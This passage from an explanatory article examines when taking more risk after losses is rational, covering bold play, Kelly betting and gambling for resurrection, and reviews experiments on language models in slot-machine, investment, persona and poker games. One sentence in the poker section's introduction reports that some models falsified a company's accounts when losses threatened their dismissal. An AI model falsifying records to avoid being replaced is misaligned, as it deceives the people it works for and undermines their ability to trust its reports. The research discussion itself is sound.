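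*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes both faults in one system, in which some agents changed direction after a few failed experiments and others kept studying a clearly futile method. The system's developers had each agent review its recent experiments and write its own policy for when to change direction. Such a policy has to depend on why an experiment failed, because no fixed number of attempts suits every problem.

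## When taking more risk from behind is the right choice

Whether betting more after a loss is sensible depends on the decision-maker's goal and on who bears the loss if the bet fails.

Someone who has lost money may take more risk for three reasons, all of which can lead to the same bet. They may still measure outcomes against their old balance, which distorts how they value the bet and makes it a mistake. Any sum below a target may be worthless to them, which can make the bet their best choice. Or someone else may bear further losses, in which case the bet can be good for the person making it but bad overall.

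### Reaching a target in an unfavourable game

Suppose a person has 50 and must repay 100 tonight, and any smaller amount is useless. A casino offers even-money bets that win 45 percent of the time. These bets lose money on average, so someone who wanted the highest average balance would not play. But this person can only reach 100 by playing, so the only decision is how much to stake.

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage solved this problem in a 1965 book, and Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains their result. Their solution is bold play, which means staking the whole balance, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. When the odds are even or unfavourable, no strategy has a better chance of reaching the goal, provided the player can stake any amount and play any number of rounds.

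For a player who always stakes the same amount, the chance of reaching the goal is

((q/p)^x − 1) / ((q/p)^a − 1)

where p is the chance of winning a bet, q = 1 − p, and x and a are the starting balance and the goal, both counted in stakes. With stakes of 10, x is 5 and a is 10.

| Stake | Average number of bets | Average total staked | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 45% |
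| 25 | 4.0 | 99 | 40% |
| 10 | 23.2 | 232 | 27% |
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 0.004% |

The chance of success in the last column follows from the total staked in the third. Each bet loses 10 percent of the stake on average, so a player who stakes 232 in total loses about 23 of the original 50 on average. The player always finishes with either 0 or 100, so an average final balance of 27 means a 27 percent chance of success. Small bets lower that chance because the player stakes more in total before finishing, and so loses more to the casino on average.

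Bold play can look just like loss chasing. A player who has 75 and a goal of 100 stakes 25. If that bet loses, the player stakes the remaining 50. The stake has doubled after a loss and risen from a third of the balance to all of it, but the player has followed the best possible plan.

Bold play is one of infinitely many optimal strategies, as Siegrist shows. A player with 60 can stake either 40, as in bold play, or 10, and has a 53.3 percent chance of success either way if the later bets are also optimal. Staking 20 lowers the chance to 51.8 percent. An observer who knew only the bold strategy would mistake the stake of 10 for an error.

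The advice reverses when the odds favour the player, and Siegrist proves that the smallest possible stake is then optimal. If each bet won 55 percent of the time, a single bet of 50 would reach the target 55 percent of the time, while betting 1 at a time would reach it more than 99.99 percent of the time.

A limit on stakes can also change the best strategy. According to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, a player with a goal of 100 and a maximum stake of 25 should still bet as boldly as the limit allows, but with a maximum of 30 this is not necessarily optimal. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* notes Dubins's finding that bold play also may not be optimal if the chance of winning depends on the player's balance. It is therefore safer to calculate the best stake for each task than to assume it is the largest one.

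### When someone else bears the losses

Economists studying corporate finance described a related problem in the 1970s. If a company has borrowed most of its money, its owners receive most of the gains if a risky project succeeds, while its lenders bear most of the losses if it fails. The owners may therefore prefer a risky project even if it lowers the company's total value.

Suppose a company has assets of 80 and owes 100. Its owner has limited liability, so the lenders cannot claim the missing 20 from the owner personally. The company can close now, or put everything into a gamble that pays 140 with probability 0.3 and 20 otherwise.

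| Outcome | Total | Lenders receive | Owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Gamble succeeds (30%) | 140 | 100 | 40 |
| Gamble fails (70%) | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Average of the gamble | 56 | 44 | 12 |

On average, the gamble destroys 24 of value, but it raises the owner's share from 0 to 12 because the lenders lose 36. An owner who calculates everything correctly and has no special dislike of losses would still make this choice, which is known as gambling for resurrection.

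The owner has a reason to gamble even before the company is insolvent. With the same assets and gamble, the owner does better on average by gambling whenever the debt is above about 54. If the debt is 60, closing leaves the owner 20, while gambling is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24 on average.

Dewatripont and Tirole (2012), in *Macroeconomic Shocks and Banking Regulation*, apply the idea to banks. In their model, whoever controls a bank can close it for a guaranteed sum, continue as before or gamble. Continuing has the highest average payoff and gambling the lowest, but shareholders still gamble once the bank's debt passes a certain level. Dewatripont (2024), in *Bank Resolution*, explains that more debt makes shareholders more willing to take risks.

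Dewatripont and Tirole's main historical example is the American savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. A sharp rise in interest rates and then a recession caused large losses at these lenders. Regulators responded by lowering capital requirements and relaxing accounting rules, which let shareholders keep control while the lenders carried more debt. Gambling for resurrection then became widespread. In the model, control should instead pass to creditors after a bad result unless shareholders put in new money. Because ordinary depositors are poorly placed to exercise that control, a regulator or deposit insurer has to do it for them.

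The losses need not be financial. Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse a leader who knows more than the public about the prospects of a war. The public cannot easily judge whether the decision to fight was sound, so it decides whether to keep the leader based on the outcome. This discourages reckless wars, but it also gives a losing leader a reason to continue even when a well-informed public would want to stop. Ending the war would mean losing office, while continuing leaves some chance of keeping it.

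The leader's incentive to continue comes from the penalty for stopping now. If the earlier losses had been smaller but the penalty were the same, the incentive would not change. The decision can still look like a result of sunk costs because it follows heavy losses. In Barkett and colleagues' fourth setting, o4-mini played an executive with a similar incentive to keep funding a failing division.

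### When the stake should shrink

A gambler who wants to build up money over many bets should do the opposite of bold play. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, considered a gambler who has an advantage and can reinvest all winnings. Staking everything each time gives the highest average balance. With even-money bets that win 55 percent of the time, the average after ten bets is 2.6 times the starting balance. But the gambler loses everything unless all ten bets win, and the chance of that is 0.25 percent.

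Kelly proposed maximising the average logarithm of the balance instead. If the gambler stakes a share f of the balance, and a win pays r for each unit staked, the average change in the logarithm is

p log(1 + rf) + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest where its slope is zero, at pr/(1 + rf) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly rule in the form used by Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, a test of AI agents that bet on football:

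f* = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

For an even-money bet with a 55 percent chance of winning, f* is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. A gambler with 500 should stake 50, then 45 after a loss or 55 after a win. With a 46 percent chance, f* is −0.08, so the gambler should not bet.

Staking too much reduces growth even when every bet is favourable. In the 55 percent game, staking 10 percent of the balance makes it grow at a typical rate of about 0.5 percent per bet, while staking 20 percent brings that rate to just below zero. A gambler who doubles the stake from 10 to 20 percent of the balance after a loss therefore gives up that growth.

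The rule keeps the share constant only if the odds and the gambler's knowledge stay the same. A larger stake after a loss is correct if the next bet is better, or if the gambler has learned something that raises their estimate of p. In practice p is uncertain, and Grady and colleagues note that the professional horse-racing bettor Bill Benter staked less than the full Kelly amount to reduce the damage from errors in his estimates.

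Kelly pointed out that maximizing the logarithm of wealth is not the right objective for every gambler. If the game ends after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values going broke compared with winning a fortune. If the gambler can bet one dollar a week and cannot reinvest the winnings, the best choice is to put each dollar on the bet with the highest expected value.

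### Why the trailing side takes risks

In a sporting contest, a narrow defeat usually counts the same as a heavy one. A team that is behind can therefore gain from a wider range of possible scores, even if its average score falls. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, measures this with

Z = (μ − μ_opp) / √(σ² + σ_opp²)

where μ is the average final score of each team and σ² its variance, a measure of how widely the score can vary. When many plays remain, the team with the higher Z has the better chance of winning. If μ is below μ_opp, Z is negative, and a larger variance moves it closer to zero.

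In one of Skinner's examples, a basketball team makes 50 percent of its two-point shots and 30 percent of its three-point shots. Its opponent takes only two-point shots and makes 55 percent of them. Switching to three-point shots costs the team 10 percent of its average score but raises the variance by 89 percent. The switch is worthwhile when the team is behind by more than about 0.39 points for each possession left. With 20 possessions left for each side, this gives the following approximate chances of winning:

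| Points behind | Only two-point shots | Only three-point shots |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.1% | 14.6% |
| 12 | 1.3% | 1.8% |

The team should take more risk when it is 12 points behind but not when it is 4 behind, because a risky play is justified only if the gain in variance outweighs the loss in average score. Lower variance helps a leading team. *Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) gives the example of a team three points ahead in the final seconds, which should generally foul on purpose to prevent a three-point shot, even though the foul gives the opponent two free throws.

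Adjusting risk to the score can give the weaker player an advantage. *Can a Weaker Player Win?* (Anselmi and Gaujal, 2026) describes a chess player with two styles. The attacking style wins 45 percent of games and loses 55 percent. The defensive style wins 10 percent, draws 75 percent and loses 15 percent. Each style loses on average, and so does every fixed plan for a two-game match. But if the player attacks in the first game, then defends after a win and attacks again after a loss, they win the match with probability 0.45 × (0.10 + 0.75) = 0.38 and lose it with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30.

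Real teams sometimes take too little risk and sometimes too much. Ice hockey teams that are behind often replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker near the end of the game. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) reports Beaudoin and Swartz's finding that coaches usually wait too long to do this.

The evidence from professional basketball is less clear. Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann (2010), in *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, found that teams took more three-point shots when behind, but that this raised their chance of winning only when they were far behind. Goldman and Rao, in *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?*, used four seasons of data and found that trailing teams adjusted their risk correctly while leading teams did not. Goldman and Rao tested how the success rates of two-point and three-point shots changed relative to each other,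 whereas Grund and colleagues looked at the effect on winning, which may partly explain the disagreement. Even with a clear objective and years of data, it is hard to tell good risk taking from bad when the true odds are unknown. Researchers testing an agent can avoid this problem by setting the odds themselves.

### A test for an agent

The first step is to state the agent's objective, including who keeps the winnings and who covers the losses. The table shows the best stake on one last even-money bet for the earlier agent, which received a budget of 500 and now has either 400 or 600.

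| Objective | 400 left, 46% chance | 600 left, 46% chance | 400 left, 55% chance | 600 left, 55% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average balance | 0 | 0 | 400 | 600 |
| Highest average logarithm of the balance | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Best chance of having at least 500 | 100 or more | 100 or less | 100 or more | 100 or less |
| Highest average surplus over 500, with someone else covering any shortfall | 400 | 600 | 400 | 600 |

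An agent that stakes 100 when it has 400 and nothing when it has 600 bets more when it is behind. In the 46 percent game, this is a mistake if the objective is the highest average balance, but it is the right choice if the agent has to return at least 500. We therefore cannot tell whether the agent is biased from its bets alone, without knowing its objective.

Researchers can then calculate the best policy for every balance the agent might reach by starting with the last round and working backwards. They give each possible final balance a value, such as 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it. For each balance before the last bet, they find the stake with the highest average value. They repeat this for each earlier round, using the values from the round after it. Anselmi and Gaujal use this method to find the best style at each score in a match.

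The results of bold play can look alarming. Suppose the agent has 400, needs 500 and can make any number of bets with a 46 percent chance of winning. Bold play starts by staking 100, then 200 if that loses. It reaches the target 75.5 percent of the time and loses everything otherwise. The average final balance is about 377. An agent that stops at 400 keeps more money on average but has no chance of reaching the target.

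Finally, researchers compare the agent's stakes with every optimal stake and measure how much each departure lowers the chance of success. A stake that lowers it from 53.3 to 51.8 percent is a much smaller error than one that makes success impossible. Errors may also have causes other than loss chasing, such as betting too much at every balance or miscalculating.

To isolate the effect of the loss, researchers can bring the agent to the same balance in two ways. In one version it starts with 500 and loses 100, and in the other it starts with 300 and wins 100. Both leave it with 400 and the same objective, odds and number of rounds left. If the agent knows the odds and each bet is independent, the best stakes are the same in both versions. If it stakes more after the loss than after the win, and only one of those stakes is optimal, that would be evidence that the loss itself is distorting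 the decision.

This comparison works only if the instructions specify the target. An agent that has received 500 may reasonably assume it should return at least 500, and one that has received 300 may aim for 300. The first agent would then take more risk after the loss because it had inferred a different objective. The agents must know the odds too, because a loss on a slot machine with hidden odds is also evidence about the next bet.

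Varying the odds can help show whether someone takes risks because they need to reach a target or because they value outcomes in a distorted way. Someone who gains nothing unless they reach the target should accept even a 1 percent chance if it is the only one left, but the bettor in the earlier break-even example would stop betting if the chance of winning fell below about 46 percent.

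## Loss chasing in repeated bets

In a slot-machine game that loses money on average, language models go bankrupt much more often when they can choose how much to bet, mainly because they keep playing after losses. The evidence that losing also makes them bet more is weaker, partly because one measure of loss chasing rises even when the bet stays the same.

### The slot machine

*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025; revised for NeurIPS 2026) reports the most detailed experiments on loss chasing. In its game, a model starts with $100 and chooses before each round whether to bet or stop. A bet wins 30 percent of the time and pays three times the stake, so each $1 bet returns 0.3 × 3 = $0.90 on average. Stopping before the first bet therefore gives the highest average balance.

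In half of the games, every bet had to be $10. In the other half, the model chose the amount, from $5 up to $100. The prompt said that the model was playing a slot machine at a casino, and listed its balance and past results. It could also contain any combination of five additions:

- a request to set a target and make decisions based on it
- a request to maximise the reward
- a hint that there may be a hidden pattern
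- the payout of three times the stake
- the 30 percent chance of winning

Each of the six models played 50 games with each of the 32 prompts under each betting rule, for a total of 3,200 games per model. Only 8 of the 32 prompts gave both the payout and the chance of winning. With the others, a model could not know that the game was unfavourable, and a small first bet could be a sensible way to learn more.

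### When the ratio rises but the bet does not

Lee and colleagues used three measures of risky betting. Betting aggression is the average share of the balance that the model stakes. Extreme betting is the proportion of bets of at least half the balance. Loss chasing was originally the proportion of bets placed straight after a loss that were larger than the losing bet. The revised version measures whether the share of the balance at stake rises after a loss, and by how much.

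The change matters because the share can rise without any decision by the player, as in this game with a fixed bet of $10:

| Round | Balance before the bet | Bet | Share of balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $10 | 10.0% | Loss |
| 2 | $90 | $10 | 11.1% | Loss |
| 3 | $80 | $10 | 12.5% | Win |
| 4 | $100 | $10 | 10.0% | |

The bet after each loss here counts as loss chasing under the revised measure but not under the original one. The player would have to lower the second-round bet to $9 to keep the share at 10 percent, and even a bet of $9.50 would count as chasing. A larger share puts the player closer to bankruptcy, but it does not show that the loss changed how the player bets.

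The minimum bet of $5 has a similar effect. With $10 left, the smallest possible bet is half of the balance, so a player who always bets the minimum can end up with a score for extreme betting.

The fixed-bet games roughly indicate how much of the rise is automatic. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, Lee and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the round number and the share staked, which is 0 if there is no trend and 1 if the share always rises. It averaged 0.11 with fixed bets and 0.44 with free bets, so LLaMA's choices of bet size probably added to the automatic rise. But the free-bet games lasted about three times as long, and a loss raises the share more when little money is left, so part of the difference could still be automatic.

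When bets were measured in dollars, the models responded more to wins than to losses. The original version reported that four models raised their bets after 14.5 percent of single wins and 22 percent of runs of five wins, compared with 7 to 10 percent of losing runs. They also kept playing slightly more often after wins (81 to 89 percent) than after losses (76 to 80 percent).

Lee and colleagues' controls do not include the direct test of loss chasing, which compares bets at the same balance after a win and after a loss.

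### Fixed and free bets

All six models went bankrupt more often when they chose their own bets:

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Rounds, $10 bets | Rounds, free bets | Average loss, free bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 | $60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 | $27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 | $11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 | $52 |
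| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 | $7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 | $17 |

Arithmetic explains much of the gap in bankruptcy rates between fixed and free bets. A player who starts with $100 and bets $10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to go bankrupt, while a player who chooses the bet size can go bankrupt in one. The average fixed-bet game lasted fewer than ten rounds for every model. A player who kept betting $10 and never stopped would eventually lose everything, but only after 100 rounds on average.

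Gemini 2.5 Flash often lost everything this way. Of its 769 bankruptcies with free bets, 320 came on the first bet, when there was no earlier loss to chase. Since a bet loses 70 percent of the time, Gemini probably staked its whole balance at the start of nearly 30 percent of its games.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA lost their money more slowly. They bet an average total of $483 and $570 per game, respectively, several times their starting money, and lost about a tenth of what they bet.

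### Giving both groups the same maximum

To separate the freedom to choose a bet from the ability to make larger bets, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum. One group had to bet that amount every time, while the other could bet any amount up to it. Three models played 50 games in each group, with all five additions in the prompt. The table shows the bankruptcy rate with fixed bets, then with free bets:

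| Model | $10 maximum | $30 maximum | $50 maximum | $70 maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% → 2% | 0% → 20% | 4% → 26% | 0% → 40% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% → 12% | 2% → 40% | 30% → 56% | 2% → 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% → 16% | 12% → 66% | 66% → 84% | 20% → 62% |

Models went bankrupt more often with free bets in all 12 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 10. In a larger run of GPT-4o mini, with 1,600 games in each group, the gap was 11 to 18 percentage points at the three higher maximums.

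But the effect depended heavily on the prompt. Without the five additions, neither GPT model went bankrupt at any of the four maximums, whether its bets were fixed or free. Gemini went bankrupt more often with free bets than with fixed bets at two maximums, and less often at the other two.

Models that could choose their bet size usually bet less than the maximum. When GPT-4o mini had to bet $70, it refused to play in 64 percent of games and never bet again after losing the first round. When it could choose any amount up to $70, it played every game, bet $21 on average and always bet again after losing the first round. The option to bet less seems to have made playing more attractive.

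Gemini played all 50 games in both groups at the $70 maximum, so unwillingness to play cannot explain its result. It averaged 2.9 rounds and $188 in total stakes per game with fixed bets, and 5.9 rounds and $282 with free bets. It went bankrupt three times as often with free bets, even though its average bet was smaller.

Lee and colleagues then checked whether the free-bet group went bankrupt more often only because it staked more in total. They counted how many games ended in bankruptcy by the time the model had staked a total of $100, and repeated this for five higher totals. In four sets of games, the free-bet group had more bankruptcies at all six totals, but the gap was usually much smaller than over whole games. For GPT-4.1 mini, the gap was 5 points at $100, 33 points at $300 and 53 points over whole games.

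This check does not fully remove the effect of playing longer. If the model stopped after staking $50, the game counts as one without a bankruptcy at every total, and the fixed-bet group may have stopped early more often. The individual differences at $100 were also too small to be reliable with about 50 games per group.

### Changing the bet after each round

Free betting lets a model choose its first bet and change it later. A further test with LLaMA 3.1 8B introduced these freedoms one at a time. The last column multiplies the average bet by the average number of rounds:

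| How the bet was set | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Rounds | Total staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always $70 | 2% | $67.8 | 18% | 1.0 | $68 |
| Model chose once, up to $70 | 5% | $36.6 | 45% | 1.9 | $70 |
| Model chose each round, up to $70 | 85% | $30.9 | 100% | 15.9 | $491 |
| Model chose each round, up to $100 | 80% | $31.1 | 100% | 15.1 | $470 |

Letting the model choose its bet once had little effect on bankruptcy, but letting it revise the bet after each round raised the bankruptcy rate from 5 to 85 percent. Raising the maximum bet to $100 had no further effect. The average bet was lower in the games with revision, so Lee and colleagues conclude that the bankruptcies came from betting again after losses rather than from large bets.

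One possible explanation is that being able to revise the bet lets a model lower it and keep playing. After two losing bets of $36.60, a player has about $27 left and can no longer afford the same bet. A player who can revise the amount might bet $10 instead and keep losing an average of 10 percent on each bet. Testing one version of the game where the model can only lower its bet, and another where it can only raise it, would show which kind of revision matters.

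The result is still harmful persistence. At a 10 percent loss per bet, the expected cost of a game rose from about $7 to about $49. But the result is weak evidence of loss chasing in the narrower sense of raising the stake to win back money.

### Targets that move

Lee and colleagues studied self-set goals in a second task, in which the model chose between investments. LLaMA and Gemma could take a 50 percent chance of 1.8 times the stake, a 25 percent chance of 3.6 times or a 10 percent chance of 9 times. Each lost 10 percent of the stake on average. A fourth option returned the money and ended the game. The four closed models had a similar menu in reverse order.

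Half of the prompts asked the model to set itself a target. Each figure below covers 800 games:

| Model | Bankrupt, no target requested | Bankrupt, target requested | Raised its target when one was requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 67.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.1% | 49.5% | 64.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.4% | 42.4% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.9% | 33.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.6% | 10.9% | 35.2% |
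| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 10.8% | 20.0% |

Across the six models, asking for a target nearly doubled the average bankruptcy rate, from 18.7 to 35.7 percent. Almost all of the increase came from the four closed models, whose average rose from 23.7 to 48.2 percent. The increase for the two open models together could be due to chance.

Some of the GPT data are unreliable because many replies reached the length limit before giving a decision. For those replies, the analysis used the last option and amount mentioned. Claude and Gemini did not have this problem, and their combined bankruptcy rate still rose from 36 to 55 percent.

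The models often raised their targets during play, which undermined the protection a target could offer by giving a gambler a reason to stop. In one game, GPT-4o mini doubled its money to $200 and then aimed for at least $500. If every bet loses on average, a model that starts with $200 and plays until it either reaches $500 or runs out of money will lose everything at least 60 percent of the time, whatever its strategy.

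How often the models moved their targets depends on what counts as a target. The table's figures for the closed models include phrases such as "reach $150", which may not always be targets. When Lee and colleagues counted only amounts that the model explicitly called a goal or said it was aiming for, the closed models raised their targets in 29 to 37 percent of games with a target request. The rate was close to zero without a request, but this method cannot detect a raised target if the model never states one.

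Models set other targets to get back to their starting balance. Claude 3.5 Haiku, with $66 left, set a target of at least $100 and calculated that it needed to gain $34. The models chose these targets themselves and, unlike the gambler who must repay a debt, faced no consequences for missing them.

Free bets had a weaker effect in this task than with the slot machine. At the same maximum, they tended to make games longer without sharply raising the bankruptcy rate. Raising the maximum had a larger effect. With fixed bets, the average bankruptcy rate rose from 5.8 percent at a $10 maximum to 46.5 percent at $70.

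### Gambling cues

The prompts may have encouraged the behaviour the experiments measured. Some included an instruction to maximise reward or a suggestion of a nonexistent hidden pattern. After several losses, the prompt could also state the length of the current losing run. In the slot-machine games with free bets, the bankruptcy rate across four of the models rose from 11.5 percent with none of the five prompt additions to 59.0 percent with all five. The requests to set a target and maximise the reward had the strongest effects.

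When only the payout and the chance of winning were added to the basic prompt, the four models went bankrupt in 20.0 percent of 200 games, compared with 11.5 percent with no additions. The rate may have been higher because the payout of three times the stake made betting look attractive. This result is the clearest evidence of poor decisions in the experiment, because the models had the information to calculate that every bet loses money on average, and the prompt did not ask them to pursue a target or look for a pattern.

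Lee and colleagues also compared prompts with the same number of additions, and found bankruptcy 5 to 8 points lower when the additions included both odds statements. The odds themselves may not have made the models more careful, because the prompts also differed in their other additions. For example, a prompt whose only two additions are the odds statements has no target, request to maximise the reward or hint about patterns, while the prompts it is compared with have at least one of these. Bankruptcy fell more clearly when the models were told that the game has a negative expected value and that stopping at once is best.

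Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt in 21 percent of free-bet games when the prompt included an example of cautious earlier play, and in 52 percent when the example showed rising bets. The other models showed no clear difference. Both examples overstated the balance after a win, but the error was larger in the one with rising bets, which may have made rising bets look more profitable than they were.

The models' explanations often mentioned winning back losses. In five of the six models, such language after a loss was 5 to 18 percentage points more common when the model chose its bet size than when the size was fixed. But the analysis searched for words such as "recover", which can also appear in an argument against chasing. In one reply listed as an example of loss recovery, GPT-4.1 mini mentioned the temptation to bet more after three losses, then warned that doing so could use up its money.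 No human readers checked the keyword rules, so the counts measure how often the models discussed recovering losses, not whether they decided to try.

### Rich and poor personas

The effect of instructions is even clearer in a slot-machine study of GPT-4.1. Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, gave the model one of three personas, each with its own starting balance and goal:

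| Persona | Starting balance | Goal | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Achieve steady growth while managing risk | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve its finances | 37.4 |

Each persona played 150 sessions of up to 50 rounds, split equally among three machines that paid double the stake on a win. One machine paid out 50 percent of the time and another 35 percent. The third started at 40 percent, and its chance of paying out rose 5 points after each consecutive loss, up to 80 percent. GPT-4.1 had no information about how any of the machines worked.

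The average of 1.1 rounds for the rich persona includes the round in which it decided to stop. The reported counts imply that it placed only 16 bets, of about $100 each, in its 150 sessions. The poor persona seems to have chosen to stop in only about five sessions. Its other sessions ended when it ran out of money or reached the limit of 50 rounds.

Dubedy's interpretation, based on prospect theory, is that the poor persona took risks because it saw its position as a loss. But the persona had not lost anything when it started, and it was instructed to take risks, while the rich persona was instructed to avoid them. The starting balances also differed by a factor of 200. Dubedy acknowledges that the data cannot rule out the possibility that the model was simply acting out stereotypes of rich and poor people.

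Personas have large effects in other tasks too. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which players race to develop AI and can take unsafe shortcuts. Changing a model's persona from the least to the most risk-seeking raised the share of unsafe choices by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points. Among 341 people, willingness to take risks in an earlier task was almost unrelated to how they played. A persona therefore works as an instruction, and a model's response to one is poor evidence of a stable attitude to risk.

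The GPT-4.1 study also found little loss chasing in the dollar amounts bet. The poor persona's bets averaged $6.74 and stayed about the same after wins and losses. The middle-income persona bet about $30 after two or more wins in a row and $25 after losses, so it was more inclined to chase wins than losses.

Continuing to play was not always a mistake. A player on the 50 percent machine breaks even on average. On the machine whose odds improved after losses, the chance of winning reached 55 percent after three losses in a row, so a player who knew the rule should have bet more at that point.

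GPT-4.1's fairness ratings differed little between the two machines, averaging 60 for the 50 percent machine and 54 for the 35 percent machine on a scale from 0 to 100. However, one session gives limited evidence of which machine is in use. A full session of 50 rounds with a typical number of wins for the 35 percent machine is about ten times as likely on that machine as on a fair one, which is strong but not conclusive evidence. Most sessions ended sooner, except those with the poor persona.

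### "Addiction" and newer models

Lee and colleagues ask in their title whether language models can develop a gambling addiction, and Ynetnews treated the answer as yes in an article headlined *Top AI models show signs of real gambling addiction*. In the revised paper, Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for behaviour that resembles symptoms in people, such as betting a larger share of their money after a loss or talking about winning money back. They do not attribute cravings or distress to the models, although they also look for traces of risky betting in the internal states of two of them.

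The word "addiction" can mislead even as a description of behaviour. Addiction in people develops over time and continues despite the harm it causes. In these experiments, every game started with no memory of earlier ones, so no habit could form. The results show how a model plays under particular instructions, and removing some of those instructions was enough to stop the two GPT models from going bankrupt.

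It is also unclear how far the results apply to the models people use now. LLaMA 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B are small, all six models predate 2026, and there appears to be no published replication with models released that year. Two studies tested other models on single gambles. Marks and Vollberg found that GPT-5.2 and several other recent models followed expected value more closely than GPT-4o mini, and Ge and colleagues found that reasoning models followed it more closely than conversational ones. Both results suggest that current reasoning models would stop betting sooner if they knew the odds.

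Newer models can be less cautious than older ones. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) gave four OpenAI models choices between a certain loss and a gamble with equal chances of losing nothing and losing a larger amount. GPT-4o gambled more often than GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 more often than GPT-4o. The gamble had the smaller average loss in only a fifth of these choices.

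A model that correctly rejects an unfavourable bet presented on its own may act differently after 15 rounds, with a target it set itself and a record of losses in the conversation. A replication with current models should therefore state the odds, leave out the hints, and compare the bets a model makes after a win with those it makes after a loss at the same balance.

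## Agents with little left to lose: poker, betting seasons and threats of dismissal

Running low on resources does not generally make language models take desperate gambles. In a poker experiment, most models played more cautiously when they had fewer chips. In a simulated season of football betting, agents lost a lot of money, but mainly because they misjudged the odds or failed to carry out their own plans. Some models broke the rules by falsifying a company's accounts when losses put them at risk of dismissal, but that is different from accepting a risky bet.

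### Poker with fewer chips

In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), six models played no-limit Texas Hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, then up to five shared cards appear in stages, with a round of betting at each stage. Two players must bet at the start of every hand, and these forced bets are called the small blind and the big blind. Players can fold, call (match the current bet) or raise, and can bet up to their whole stack of chips (going all-in).

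Each table had six players, normally with 1,000 chips each and blinds of 5 and 10. Rong and colleagues measured how often a model chose to put chips in, and how often it raised, before any shared cards appeared. At tables where all six players were copies of the same model, GPT-5.4 entered about 45 percent of hands and raised in about 21 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro entered about 18 to 23 percent.

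Rong and colleagues then made chips scarcer in two ways. In one experiment, a single player had 500 or 100 chips while the others kept 1,000. In the other, everyone kept 1,000 chips but the big blind rose in three steps from 10 to 50, 100 and 200. The middle columns of the table show the average change, in percentage points, each time the big blind rose.

| Model | Hands entered, per step | Hands raised, per step | Response to a smaller stack |
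|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4.75 | −3.06 | Entered and raised less |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −4.67 | −2.22 | Entered and raised less, with the largest fall in hands entered |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −3.91 | −2.46 | Entered and raised less |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.28 | −3.72 | Kept entering, but raised less at 100 chips |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | −2.18 | −0.82 | Entered slightly fewer hands |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.26 | −0.12 | Barely changed |

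The models responded similarly in both experiments. GPT-5.4's trend implies that it raised about half as often at the highest blinds as at the lowest. No model became markedly more aggressive when it was short of chips. The results for the smaller stacks are less certain because they come from 10 runs of 100 hands per stack size, compared with 30 runs per blind level.

### Was the caution correct?

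Having few chips changes the best way to play, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. The most a player can win from each opponent is the amount the player has put in. Some hands are worth playing with 1,000 chips because they occasionally win a very large pot, but they lose that advantage with 100. A player with few chips can therefore be right to enter fewer hands.

Raising less is harder to justify. The usual advice for a player with about ten big blinds, which is 100 chips here, is to go all-in or fold. Suppose the small blind has a weak hand and everyone else except the big blind has folded. If the small blind goes all-in and the big blind calls, the weak hand wins 35 percent of the time. Let F be the chance that the big blind folds instead.

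An all-in bet that is reasonable with 100 chips can be reckless with 1,000. If each player has 100 chips, folding leaves the small blind with 95. Going all-in leaves an average of 110F + 70(1 − F), where F is the chance that the other player folds, and this is more than 95 if F is above 62.5 percent. If each player has 1,000 chips, folding leaves 995 and going all-in leaves an average of 1,010F + 700(1 − F), so F would have to be above 95 percent.

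A small raise often works badly with a short stack. If a player with 100 chips raises to 30 and the big blind goes all-in, the player must put in 70 more to compete for a pot of 205, including that 70. A 34 percent chance of winning justifies the call, so the player will often have to risk the whole stack anyway. Going all-in immediately at least gives the opponent a chance to fold.

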